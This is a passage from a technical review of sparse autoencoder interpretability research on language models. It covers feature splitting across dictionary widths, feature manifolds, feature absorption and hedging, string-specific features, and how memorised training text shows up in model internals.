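By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-narrowest SAE were novel compared with the narrowest. One of them fired on "make sure", and its nearest features in the narrower SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. According to Shi and colleagues, adding all the novel features reduced the squared error by about 10%. The differences between widths are probably not just random variation between training runs. When Leask and colleagues trained two SAEs with 3,072 features from different random starting points, 94% of the features in one had a close match in the other.

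Some of the remaining features in the wider SAEs resembled several features in a narrower one, which suggested that they were combinations. To decompose these features, the researchers trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder vectors of another SAE. It had a dictionary of 2,304 meta-features and was trained on 49,152 decoder vectors, with about four meta-features active on each vector. The decoder vector for an Albert Einstein feature decomposed into meta-features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

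The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors. In a test on 1,000 features, a language model given descriptions of a feature's meta-features picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-features also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar width. Leask and colleagues concluded that no single width gives a complete set of indivisible features, and recommended choosing the width to suit the task.

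A feature for one name looks less like an isolated table entry because part of what it writes also appears in other features, but entries in a lookup table can share parts too. If a model memorised separate facts about Einstein and Max Planck, both entries could write the direction for physics. The 45% of variance that the meta-SAE left unexplained could also include content specific to single features. Shi and colleagues point out that reconstructing decoder vectors with a meta-SAE doesn't test when the features fire or what happens when researchers change them.

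### Features that tile a continuous shape

Splitting can continue for a different reason if the model represents something continuous. Researchers call such a representation a feature manifold, a curve or surface in activation space where nearby points have similar meanings. Shi and colleagues report that Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 small arranges days of the week, months and years in circles.

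A ReLU feature responds along one direction, so an SAE can cover a circle with many features that each fire on a short arc. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs with up to dozens of features on points from a circle. The loss kept falling slightly as they added features and the arcs got shorter. If a model represents the days of the week on a circle, a feature covering one short arc could fire only on "Tuesday" and look token-specific, even though the model uses a single circle for all seven days.

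The circle could support either a lookup or a rule, such as moving two places round it to find the day after tomorrow. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, Engels and colleagues found that transferring only the circular part of the activations from one prompt to another had most of the effect of transferring the whole layer, so the answer depends on information in the circle. GPT-2 small also has clear circles but answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly, so finding a circle doesn't by itself show that the model calculates with it.

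Michaud and colleagues also asked how tiling would affect the search for rare features. They treated SAE training as a choice of how many SAE features to assign to each feature of the model. If feature $i$ of the model is present with probability $p_i$, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on it when it receives $n_i$ SAE features, training should minimise

$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

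where $N$ is the dictionary width. When each feature of the model needs just one SAE feature, the SAE learns the $N$ most common ones. A manifold can keep reducing the loss as it receives more SAE features, and a common manifold may then take capacity from rare features.

Suppose $p_i$ is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and the loss on each manifold falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of the model's features that the SAE finds grows only as

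$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, for example, a dictionary ten times as wide finds only 6.3 times as many features. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold and the rest were simple on/off features. An SAE with 100 million latents found only about 3 million of the model's features, and nearly all its other latents tiled the manifold.

Michaud and colleagues couldn't tell whether real SAEs behave this way, because nobody knows the true values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. When they varied the points' distance from the centre as well as their direction, the SAEs stopped tiling early, so manifolds of that kind may cause little trouble. But Shi and colleagues describe later experiments on Llama 3.1 8B in which five SAE designs spread each manifold over many more features than it has dimensions. To represent calendar years, most of the SAEs learned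 some features for the final digit and others for the decade.

### What tracking a feature across widths can show

Tracking features across dictionary widths is most useful when a feature that looked like a lookup-table entry splits in a wider dictionary. If a feature for one token splits into several whose effects on the output depend on context, the model doesn't treat that token the same way everywhere. This is true whether the model's code is local or compositional. It rules out a lookup based on the token alone, but not a larger table with an entry for each token in each context. The split alone would not be enough evidence because, as with the two round clusters, an SAE can split a feature even when the data has no finer structure.

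A feature that doesn't split as the dictionary grows isn't necessarily a stored entry. In layer 0 of GPT-2 small, no feature can respond to context, so a token's feature can't split by topic at any width. In later layers, the dictionary may still be too narrow to split the feature, or most of the added features may go to tiling.

A very narrow feature that appears only in a wide dictionary is weak evidence of memorisation. If SAEs learn features roughly in order of frequency, rare features will appear only in wide dictionaries, whether the model memorised the text or represents it by a general method. Bricken and colleagues found features that follow a phrase from software licences, but only in their wider dictionaries, which is consistent with both explanations.

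Researchers could make such results easier to interpret by training the same series of SAEs on a network known to use a rule, such as a small network that correctly solves addition problems it has never seen. That network's features would probably also become narrower as dictionary width increased. If a language model's features narrowed no faster under the same conditions, the narrowing would not be evidence of memorisation.

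## How feature absorption disguises a general rule as a set of exceptions

In feature absorption, a general feature does not activate on a special case, and a narrower feature represents the general content there instead. A single direction that a model uses for thousands of words can therefore look like a rule with memorised exceptions, because the SAE splits it into a general feature that misses some words and a separate feature for each of those words.

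### The feature that misses "short"

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named the problem in *A is for Absorption* (2024), after testing whether SAE features track the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts containing examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at the new word's position. Each probe is a simple classifier that finds the direction that best separates words starting with its letter from all others. They then looked for features in GemmaScope's SAEs that made the same distinction.

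No SAE had letter features as accurate as the probes. In SAEs with a low L0, the letter features were usually right when they fired but missed many words. In SAEs with a high L0, they caught more words but also fired on wrong ones.

One layer 3 SAE, with about 16,000 features and an L0 of 59, has a feature that fires on most words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 1, is 0.81. But the feature doesn't fire on " short", even though the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. A token-specific feature for "short", "SHORT" and similar variants fires instead. Its decoder vector has a cosine of 0.12 with the probe direction, about a fifth of the main feature's. But the token-specific feature fires about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly as much of the "starts with S" direction to the activation as the main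 feature does.

To see whether the model uses this, Chanin and colleagues compared the model's raw score for the correct letter with its average score for the other 25. Ablating the "short" feature reduced the difference by more than 6, while ablating any other feature changed it by less than 0.5. Ablating only the part of the "short" feature at right angles to the probe direction had no such effect. The feature therefore supplied the letter through the same direction that the main feature uses for other S-words.

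### Why absorption lowers the loss

Let $p$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $c$ the direction for everything specific to "short", where both have length one and are at right angles. For simplicity, let the activation $h$ be $p$ on other S-words, $p + c$ on "short" and zero elsewhere. An SAE can reconstruct these activations perfectly in two ways.

| | Separate features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
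| Encoder of the general feature | $\mathrm{ReLU}(p \cdot h)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}((p - c) \cdot h)$ |
| Its value on other S-words | 1 | 1 |
| Its value on "short" | 1 | 0 |
| What the "short" feature adds | $c$ | $p + c$ |
| Active features on "short" | 2 | 1 |
| Sparsity penalty on "short" | $2\lambda$ | $1.41\lambda$ |

The general feature goes silent because $(p - c) \cdot (p + c) = 1 - 1 = 0$.

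Absorption reduces the penalty on "short" by as much as the combined feature did for "the" in physics text, since $p + c$ again has length $\sqrt{2}$, but it uses fewer dictionary features. An SAE with the combined feature still needs another for the rest of physics, because physics text contains many words besides "the". With absorption, two features cover every case because "short" never occurs without its S.

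Training can also reach the absorbing solution gradually. Suppose the "short" feature takes over a fraction $\delta$ of the general direction, so that it adds $c + \delta p$ and the general feature supplies the remaining $1 - \delta$. The penalty on "short" is then

$$\lambda\left(1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}\right)$$

which falls steadily from $2\lambda$ at $\delta = 0$ to $1.41\lambda$ at $\delta = 1$. Chanin and colleagues proved the corresponding result for decoder vectors of any length, where the penalty is $(2 - \delta)\lambda$.

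The saving is larger when the token-specific part is stronger. If that part has length $a$ instead of 1, full absorption saves

$$\lambda\left(1 + a - \sqrt{1 + a^2}\right)$$

on each occurrence. A cosine of 0.12 with the general direction corresponds to $a \approx 8.3$, which gives a saving of $0.94\lambda$, compared with $0.59\lambda$ when $a = 1$. Averaged over the training text, the saving is also proportional to how often the word occurs, so the loss favours absorption most for common words.

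Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect in a toy setting with four known directions and an SAE with four features. The SAE recovered all four directions when they occurred independently, but learned absorption when one direction occurred only together with another. In a slightly larger setting, absorption also appeared in an SAE that limits the number of active features instead of using a sparsity penalty, because absorption leaves room for another active feature.

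The general feature sometimes still fires weakly when the specific direction is present. When the researchers let the strength of the general direction vary, its feature fired at 0.22 on inputs where both directions had strength 1, and not at all when the general direction's strength fell to 0.75. They call this partial absorption. It also appeared when the specific direction occurred without the general one 5% of the time, so it doesn't require a perfect hierarchy.

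### How often absorption occurs

To measure absorption in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues had to separate it from ordinary feature splitting. One layer 0 SAE, for example, splits the letter "L" into a lowercase feature and a capital feature, which together cover the letter well. They trained k-sparse probes, classifiers limited to $k$ SAE features. If allowing one more feature raised the F1 score by more than 0.03, they counted that feature as one of the letter's main features. "L" had two, since the second feature added about 0.08 and each later one less than 0.01.

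They then found the words that the ordinary probe classified correctly but on which all the main features were silent. For each, they estimated the effect of ablating every active feature. A word counted as absorbed if the feature with the largest effect had a cosine above 0.025 with the probe direction and an effect at least 1.0 larger than any other feature's. The absorption rate is

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed words}}{\text{words the probe classifies correctly}}$$

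If the probe recognises 500 S-words, of which the main features miss 100, and 60 of those 100 have a clear absorbing feature, the absorption rate is 60 / 500 = 0.12.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of GemmaScope SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 features. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0. It varied widely between letters but showed no obvious pattern across layers 0 to 17. According to Shi and colleagues, the mean rates reached about 0.35, so in the worst cases absorption caused the main features to miss about a third of the recognisable words. Chanin's team also found absorption in SAEs they trained on early layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

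These rates are probably too low, since they leave out partial absorption and cases where several features share the general content. But Shi and colleagues point out that the thresholds are set by hand and that nobody has estimated the test's false positive rate. The cosine threshold of 0.025 filters out little, since a random direction in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions exceeds it about 11% of the time, so nearly all the evidence comes from the ablation. A cosine as high as the "short" feature's 0.12 would almost never occur by chance.

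The ablation also limits where the test works. By about layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, attention has copied the letter to the end of the prompt, so removing it at the word itself has little effect. For later layers, Chanin and colleagues suggest replacing the ablation with a calculation. If $u$ is the probe direction, the share of the letter information that feature $i$ supplies is

$$\frac{f_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot u)}{x \cdot u}$$

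Suppose the activation has strength 10 along the probe direction, and a token-specific feature whose cosine with that direction is 0.12 fires at 50. The feature supplies 50 × 0.12 = 6, or 60% of the total. This version can also detect partial absorption, because a researcher can add up the shares of several features and allow the main ones to fire weakly. It is faster than ablation and works in any layer, but it doesn't show that the model uses the information.

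Researchers don't agree on what counts as absorption. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines it as the general feature failing to fire on part of the specific concept. That definition would include cases where no other feature carries the missing content, which are simply SAE errors.

### What absorption does to the evidence for memorisation

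The ablations show that the model gets the first letter of "short" from the same direction as for other S-words, which contradicts the idea that it memorised "short" as an exception. A researcher who studied only the SAE's features would see one feature that fires on most S-words and a token-specific feature for each word it misses. This pattern suggests that the model has a rule for most S-words and has memorised the rest.

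Word frequency makes it easier to mistake absorption for memorisation. If a model does memorise individual words, the common ones are likely candidates because it has seen them most often. Absorption should also favour common words, because they are the most likely to have their own features and absorbing them reduces the sparsity penalty most. Finding that the exceptions are common words therefore wouldn't favour memorisation over absorption. The expectation about absorption follows from the loss function, and Chanin and colleagues didn't test whether common words are absorbed more often.

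Ablation can mislead in the same way. The token-specific "short" feature also carries general information, so removing it removes that information too. A researcher who then saw the model fail to identify the first letter might wrongly conclude that the feature stored the fact that "short" starts with S.

Editing the general feature can also produce apparent exceptions. Chanin and colleagues turned off the feature for a word's true first letter and turned on the feature for another letter. In layers 7 to 9, edits with the best SAEs often made the model switch to the new letter, but the averages hid large differences between words. For some words the model switched completely, and for others it didn't switch at all. Absorption would explain the words that didn't change, because their letter information would be in a feature the researchers hadn't edited. The edits also worked better in narrower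 SAEs, where absorption is less common.

However, absorption doesn't show that the model follows a rule at every step. Gemma 2 2B receives " short" as a single token, without its separate letters, so it must have learned during training that this token starts with S. It may well look this up separately for each token, and the gaps in the general feature aren't evidence for or against that. The experiment shows that once the model has identified the first letter, it records the result in a shared direction that later layers read in the same way for different words.

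### How to check a token-specific feature

The most direct check for absorption uses a probe for the general property. The feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector and the probe direction measures how much of the general content the feature adds. If this is close to what the general feature adds on other words, absorption is likely. The cosine similarity between the decoder vector and the probe direction isn't enough by itself, because it leaves out how strongly the feature activates. For the "short" feature, the cosine looked small until Chanin and colleagues took its strong activation into account.

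The next step is to ablate the component along the probe direction and the remainder separately. If only the component along the probe direction affects the answer, as it did for "short", the later layers are using general information. If the remainder has most of the effect, the model may have a separate route for this token, which would be better evidence for lookup. The probe could also have missed part of the general direction, so this result would need a second test, such as transferring the remainder to another word's activation to see whether the model then gives the original word's answer.

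Both checks require the researcher to know which general property to look for, but absorption also leaves a mismatch between the general feature's encoder and decoder that can be found without knowing this. In the derivation above, the general feature adds $p$ but responds to $p - c$, so its encoder pattern has a negative component along the absorbed token's direction. Chanin and colleagues suggest searching for such mismatches, but warn that these may have other causes.

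### Feature hedging in narrow dictionaries

Narrow dictionaries have the opposite problem, called feature hedging. An SAE with too few features to represent two correlated properties separately may blend them into one. *Feature Hedging* (2025) attributes this to the squared reconstruction error, which is lower when the SAE reconstructs several properties partially than when it reconstructs one perfectly.

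Suppose an SAE has a single feature to cover both $p$ and $c$, and that $c$ is present in a share $r$ of the cases where $p$ is. If the feature's direction is $\cos\alpha\, p + \sin\alpha\, c$, the reconstruction error is smallest when

$$\tan 2\alpha = \frac{2r}{1 - r}$$

If $c$ is present in a fifth of the cases, the angle is about 13 degrees and the best direction is $0.97p + 0.23c$. For any $r$ between 0 and 1, the best direction lies between $p$ and $p + c$, so a pure general feature is never best. The loss curves in *Feature Hedging* have their minimum in the same range. The paper also found hedging between properties that tend not to occur together, where a feature for one takes on a negative component of the other. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't remove this, but an SAE with enough features recovered the true directions.

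Dorrell's theory gives a related result for a dictionary that has a feature for "dog" but none for "labrador". If "labrador" never occurs without "dog", an optimal dictionary of this kind must mix some of the labrador direction into the "dog" feature, even if the model stores the two at right angles. A general feature with a strict special case is therefore unstable at any width, because wide dictionaries tend to leave gaps in it and narrow ones tend to mix in the special case.

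Unlike absorption, which can imitate memorisation, hedging can hide it. If a model keeps a separate direction for one token or document, a narrow SAE may merge that direction into a more common feature that often occurs with it. The researcher would then find only what looks like a general feature. Training a wider SAE would help to separate the two, but it would also increase absorption.

Changing L0 doesn't avoid the problem. Shi and colleagues describe 2026 experiments in which SAEs mixed correlated features when L0 was too low and produced different, degenerate mixtures when it was too high. The researchers concluded that L0 is too low in many commonly used SAEs. Shi and colleagues also caution that a merged feature isn't always an error, because the model itself may have merged the two properties.

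### Designs that reduce absorption

Matryoshka SAEs penalise absorption more heavily. They arrange the features in nested groups, and each group has to reconstruct the activation without the features outside it. Suppose the general feature is in the smallest group and the "short" feature is only in a larger one. If the general feature fires on "short", the smallest group reconstructs $p$ and misses $c$, for a squared error of 1. If it doesn't fire, the group misses both, for an error of 2. Absorption adds 1 to the loss and subtracts only $0.59\lambda$, so it no longer lowers the loss overall unless $\lambda$ is above about 1.7. This protection fails if the "short" feature is also in the smallest group, which is most likely for very common words.

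The smallest group is also a narrow dictionary, so it is prone to hedging. In the calculation above, its best general feature would lean towards the most common special cases instead of pointing exactly along $p$. Matryoshka SAEs may therefore replace some absorption with hedging.

The loss in reconstruction quality can be small, as it was in Bhalla and colleagues' comparison with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) describes an earlier test on artificial data with a known hierarchy, in which standard SAEs absorbed the general features and Matryoshka SAEs reduced this absorption.

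SAEBench, the most widely used set of SAE evaluations, includes an absorption test. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Matryoshka SAEs did best at moderate L0 across SAEBench's evaluations as a whole. But Shi and colleagues note that SAEBench's comparison evaluated each SAE only once and matched the SAEs on amount of training text, not computation.

Small differences in these scores may mean little. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, each from three random starting points. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several other scores, a different variant scored best from each starting point. The audit left out the absorption test because it diagnoses one specific fault rather than general quality, so the test's reliability is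 still an open question.

An orthogonality penalty instead acts on the decoder, adding to the loss when decoder vectors point in similar directions. In the simple case, the absorbing feature has a cosine of 0.71 with the general one, so a penalty on squared cosines would add 0.5 times the penalty's strength. It would add nothing if the features stayed separate. A token-specific feature with a cosine of 0.12 would add only about 0.014 times the penalty's strength, even though absorption lowers the rest of the loss more in that case. A penalty strong enough to prevent absorption there could also push apart features whose directions really are similar in the model, such as those for related words.

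Even an SAE design that eliminated absorption wouldn't show how the model organises its knowledge. Shi and colleagues make this point about Matryoshka SAEs, whose nested groups impose a hierarchy in advance, whether or not the model uses one.

### When absorbing solutions are optimal

The proof by Chanin and colleagues compares solutions along one path, from separate features to full absorption. As Shi and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that the absorbing solution is the best possible solution. It also assumes that the directions are at right angles and always have the same strength.

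*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves a more general result about hierarchies. Absorption patterns, such as one feature firing on border collies and another on all other dog breeds, can be partial minima, which means that the SAE can't reduce its loss by changing only its encoder or only its decoder. Training could therefore settle on an absorbing solution even if a better one existed. Dorrell's conditions, by contrast, apply to the best solutions. They are necessary but not sufficient, so they don't show whether a particular SAE will absorb or split.

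Zhang, Yuan and colleagues derived an exact threshold, but for a different kind of absorption, in which the specific features disappear and only the general one remains. In their model, $k$ specific concepts from one family are present at once, such as apple, banana and pear. Each adds the shared family direction plus a part of its own with length $\alpha$. An SAE can use $k$ specific features and reconstruct everything, or use one general feature and accept a squared error of $\alpha^2 k$. If each active feature costs $\lambda$, the general feature alone is cheaper when

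$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}$$

With three concepts and $\alpha = 1$, the threshold is 1.5. With only one concept, the general feature is never the better option, because either option uses one active feature and the specific feature reconstructs the activation perfectly. The first-letter task has only one word at each position, so this threshold can't explain why the "starts with S" feature doesn't activate on "short".

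On artificial data, the formula predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 settings, but this test only compared the same two options by calculation and didn't train any SAEs. When the researchers trained SAEs, the results roughly matched the prediction in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, the SAEs kept both a general feature and specific ones, which the main formula doesn't cover.

Trained SAEs may not reach the optimal solution. Plascencia trained 200 SAEs on artificial data with 256 known directions in 64 dimensions. In most settings, some directions occurred only when a particular other direction did. No SAE merged such a pair in the way the theory predicts, and none recovered all the true directions. Their reconstructions were nearly perfect, but they used 10 to 28 times as many active features as the data required, and most true directions had no close match in the dictionary.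 Training one group of SAEs for twice as long made almost no difference. A further 3,300 SAEs, trained by a more common method on a wider range of settings, didn't merge any pairs either.

These results are compatible with the absorption that Chanin and colleagues found in real SAEs. Plascencia used a basic SAE design, a strict definition of merging and data in which about eight overlapping directions were often active at once. The toy experiments that produced absorption used only a few directions, all at right angles to each other, which the SAE could easily recover. If an SAE never recovers the general direction, it has no general feature that could develop gaps, so the proofs about absorption may apply only where an SAE has already recovered the model's directions fairly well.

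## Features that follow a fixed string of text

The main example of string-specific features comes from the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied. Several of its features fire in turn along the phrase "MERCHANTABILITY or FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE". Each feature makes the next token more likely, and when that token appears, the next feature fires. This looks like the model reproducing memorised text one token at a time.

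### The software licence phrase

Bricken and colleagues found other chains like this and compared them to finite state automata, machines that move between a fixed set of states. Many are general. In one, a feature fires on words in capitals and predicts an underscore, and another fires on the underscore and predicts more capitals. Together they can produce any variable name in the style of ARRAY_MAX_VALUE. The licence chain works in the same way but produces only one phrase.

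In a one-layer model, an MLP feature in a chain can affect later features only through the token the model outputs, because the only attention step comes before the MLP. The chain is therefore a series of separate predictions, and no feature in it has to represent the whole phrase.

The chain appears only in the wider dictionaries, such as the fifth of the six. The fifth dictionary's width is between the third's 16,384 features and the sixth's 131,072, so it must be 65,536 if all the widths are powers of two.

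Bricken and colleagues describe this as apparent memorisation for two main reasons. The phrase is standard legal language that appears at the top of files under popular open-source licences, so the model probably saw it many times. The features are also nearly binary and respond to a very specific situation, as Henighan and colleagues' theory of datapoint features predicts. Bricken's team was somewhat surprised to find anything so narrow in a model with only 512 neurons, and expected the mechanism to be noisy because it is deep in superposition.

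Their discussion doesn't report how often these features fire outside the licence, the effect of ablating them, or whether they still fire when earlier words change. These gaps matter because simple statistics could produce the same predictions. If nearly every "FITNESS FOR A" continues with "PARTICULAR PURPOSE", a model only has to learn which token usually follows the last few. A researcher could test this by putting "FOR A PARTICULAR" into unrelated text in capitals. If the feature on "PARTICULAR" still fired and predicted "PURPOSE", it would depend on a few recent tokens rather than the licence as a whole.

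The team also trained an SAE on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. As in Heap and colleagues' random models, many features fired on single tokens. Others fired on apparently arbitrary parts of LaTeX documents or code, and the team couldn't interpret them sensibly, so training seems to matter more for context-dependent features. But they compared the shuffled model's features with those of the 4,096-feature dictionary, which is probably too narrow to show the licence chain, so the comparison doesn't show whether a wide SAE would find such a chain in a random model.

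### COVID-19 and "pone"

Two other features in the same model are narrow but respond to strings that appear in many different texts. One, in the dictionary with 16,384 features, predicts the "19" in "COVID-19". Bricken and colleagues describe it as a trigram feature, one that deals with a sequence of three tokens. Attention could in principle make this prediction alone, but the model also uses its MLP.

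The other feature fires on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations such as "@pone.0082392", and predicts the full stop that follows. It fires on 0.02% of tokens, so it would have fired about 1.6 million times on the 8 billion activations used to train the SAE. It occasionally fires on "pgen" and "pcbi", the codes for two related journals, and it doesn't predict the article number, so it represents part of the citation format rather than the text of a particular citation.

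A second model, trained on the same data from a different random starting point, had a feature with nearly the same activations as the "pone" feature (a correlation of 0.98). The feature is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run. The match doesn't help distinguish statistics from memorisation, though, because both models saw the same strings equally often and could have memorised the same ones.

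Predicting the "19" in "COVID-19" is a kind of memorised lookup, since the names of other diseases don't help. But learning a name is different from memorising a passage. Many writers use "COVID-19" independently, so the words around it vary, whereas the hundreds of words around a phrase in a software licence stay the same from copy to copy. Measuring how much the text before each firing varies would therefore distinguish these cases better than counting the firings.

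### Recitation and recollection

Researchers usually define a memorised passage as one the model can reproduce. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* counts a sequence as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, produces the next 32 exactly. Following a classification by Prashanth and colleagues, it calls this recitation if the sequence appears more than five times in the training data, and recollection otherwise.

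The licence phrase is too short to meet this definition, although a whole licence header could. The study would probably have excluded the header anyway, because it removed code samples, which often contained boilerplate. It also removed sequences with repeating parts, since a model can continue those from the pattern alone.

The remaining sequences still contain much text that a model can predict without memorising it. After 10,000 training steps, Pythia 1B already predicted more than 80% of the tokens in memorised sequences correctly, but this was only about twice the share for sequences it never memorised. Requiring 32 correct tokens in a row exaggerates such differences. If a model gets each token right 95% of the time, independently, it completes all 32 only 19% of the time, compared with 72% of the time if it gets each token right 99% of the time.

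Repetition also isn't enough for memorisation, since one comparison group contained sequences that appeared more than five times but that the model couldn't reproduce. Training on a memorised sequence helped the model predict it more strongly than training on a comparison sequence did. The study measured this with the cosine between the parameter change that a sequence causes and the change that would most reduce the error on it. The average was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited sequences, about 0.25 for recollected ones and about 0.18 for both comparison groups. Recited and recollected sequences both had higher averages than the comparison groups, so the limit of five occurrences that separates them is a convention.

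Some recollected text may be less rare than it seems. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, examined sequences that Pythia 6.9B had memorised, of which 94% appeared at least once per five million training examples. The researchers read the other 6% and sorted them into four types:

| Type | Share | Why the sequence seems rare |
|---|---|---|
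| Template | 54% | The fixed text is common, and the prompt usually supplies the part that varies |
| Variation | 21% | Other copies differ in spacing, punctuation or wording |
| Induction | 17% | The text continues a pattern, such as a list of numbers |
| Composition | 8% | The text combines common patterns by a rule that the prompt makes clear |

In all these cases, either an exact search had missed other copies, or an earlier version of the model could produce the sequence before training on it. A licence is a template, so a version with a new author's name may appear only once in that exact form, even though the model has seen nearly all of its text thousands of times.

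Huang and colleagues also tested whether a model can memorise a passage it has seen once. They inserted a new passage into one batch of 128 training examples and continued training Pythia 6.9B. At best, the model reproduced about 12 tokens, or about five if the tokens were shuffled. Larger batches weakened the effect, and Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024. This makes memorisation after one exposure unlikely at this size, but the recollected group in the 2026 study also includes sequences that appeared up to five times.

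An SAE is likely to miss recollected text. The one-layer model was trained on 100 billion tokens, and its SAEs were trained on 8 billion activations. If these activations were a random sample from the same text, each position in a passage that appeared five times would be sampled only 0.4 times on average, compared with about 800 times for a licence that appeared 10,000 times. Bricken and colleagues also excluded features that fired on less than one token in a million, because almost none were interpretable and they seemed to be by-products of SAE training. A feature for a passage that appeared five times would fall far below that limit.

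String-specific features are therefore much easier to find for recited text. But SAE training would favour learning them most for such text anyway, since Dooms and Wilhelm found that SAEs reconstruct frequent sequences with less error and fewer active features.

### Suppressing memorised text through SAE features

If SAE features store memorised text, turning them down should stop a model from reproducing it. Mashnoor, Akyash and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CircuitGuard*, using code that describes electronic circuits. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,000 circuit designs, marked about 300 of these as if they were a company's private property, and held out another 100 designs from training.

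To choose features, the researchers compared average activations on 100 marked designs, $P$, with those on the 100 held-out designs, $D$. For feature $i$, with value $z_i(x)$ on design $x$, they calculated

$$\Delta_i = \left|\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P} z_i(x) - \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D} z_i(x)\right|$$

They selected 275 features across layers 18 to 28 for which this difference exceeded a threshold. When the model wrote new code, they multiplied these features by $1-\alpha$ and passed the result back into the model.

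This selection method strongly favours features that many designs share, so it is poorly suited to finding features for individual designs. A feature that fires with strength 1 on every marked design and on no held-out design has a difference of 1. A feature that fires with the same strength on only one marked design has a difference of 0.01, so it would have to fire 100 times as strongly to reach the same difference.

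Some of the selected features may reflect the designs' subject rather than whether the model trained on them. The marked designs included cryptographic circuits and specialised accelerators. Unless the held-out designs had the same mix, a feature for cryptography could pass the test even if the model had memorised nothing. Held-out designs of the same types as the marked ones would be a better control.

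Suppressing the features changed the model's output. For counters and similar circuits, when 30 features were suppressed, similarity to the original design stayed above 0.9 until $\alpha$ reached 0.6, then fell to 0.4 at $\alpha = 1.4$. By the formula, $\alpha = 1$ ablates a feature and higher values reverse its effect, so the largest changes occurred when the features' effects were reversed.

Suppression also reduced the share of working code to 36%, after training on the designs had raised it from 24% to 42%. In one group of circuits, the strongest setting made the output 90% different from the original design, but its quality score was only 4 out of 10. Some of the drop in similarity may therefore come from worse code. Mashnoor and colleagues don't report a comparison with suppressing the same number of random features, which would show how much of the effect came from their choice of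 features.

The paper interprets the features as capturing general patterns. Features chosen on circuits without memory kept 85% of their effect on circuits with memory and 78% on arithmetic units. These figures are uncertain, because the paper elsewhere gives transfer rates of 12–15% and a count of 1,552 features. If the transfer is real, it is evidence against the features being string-specific, because a feature that stored the text of one circuit should have little effect on a different kind of circuit.

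*Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) uses SAE features with explanations written by a language model such as GPT-4. It steers a model by changing the model's activation along a feature's decoder vector, and scales the change by the feature's largest observed activation so that its size is comparable between features. Features with clear descriptions tend to apply to many texts, so if steering with one stops a model from reciting a passage, it may only have pushed the model towards different subject matter or wording. To show that the feature stores the passage, researchers would also need to find that steering has little effect on similar passages the model hasn't memorised.

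### Memorised text without a feature of its own

A model can also reproduce a passage without having a feature for it. *Guess or Recall?* describes experiments by Huang and colleagues in which a memorised passage depended on several trigger tokens. They started from saved versions of Pythia and trained two copies on nearly the same data. One copy also saw new passages from web pages published after Pythia's training data was collected. The other served as a control, so the difference between the copies shows the effect of seeing those passages.

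The researchers gave the first copy the opening of a memorised passage and replaced its activation at one token and one layer with an activation from random text. If the model no longer produced a later token of the passage, that token depended on the replaced activation. No single activation in the opening determined the whole passage. Many later tokens didn't depend on the opening in this way and often followed from ordinary sentence structure, as a closing bracket follows from an opening one.

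This is evidence against a single string-specific feature that starts the recitation and contains all the text that follows. It is weaker evidence against several features that hold copies of the same information, because each test replaced the activation at only one place, and a second copy elsewhere could have kept the prediction unchanged.

A further experiment moved activations between the two copies of Pythia 160M, to see whether the control could produce memorised tokens using what it had learned from other text. About a quarter of the memorised tokens were already correct in the control, so the researchers set those aside. For the rest, they measured how well each attention or MLP component of the control could replace the corresponding one in the copy that had seen the passages:

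$$R = \frac{p_{\text{in}} - p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{out}} - p_{\text{none}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{out}}$ is how often the control produces the memorised token when it receives the other copy's output from that component. The rate is $p_{\text{in}}$ when the control receives only the component's input and computes the output with its own weights, and $p_{\text{none}}$ when it receives neither. If $p_{\text{out}}$ is 60%, $p_{\text{in}}$ is 40% and $p_{\text{none}}$ is 10%, then $R$ is (40 − 10)/(60 − 10) = 0.6, so the control's own weights reproduce 60% of the component's effect.

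Most components had values above 0.5, so the model used much of the same computation for memorised passages as for other text. The values were only about 0.3 for the MLPs in layers 1 and 3 and for attention in layers 1 and 4, so these components probably store some of what is specific to the passages. Early layers could still write a direction for one passage, which later layers would process by general methods. Huang and colleagues didn't train SAEs, so they couldn't check for such a direction.

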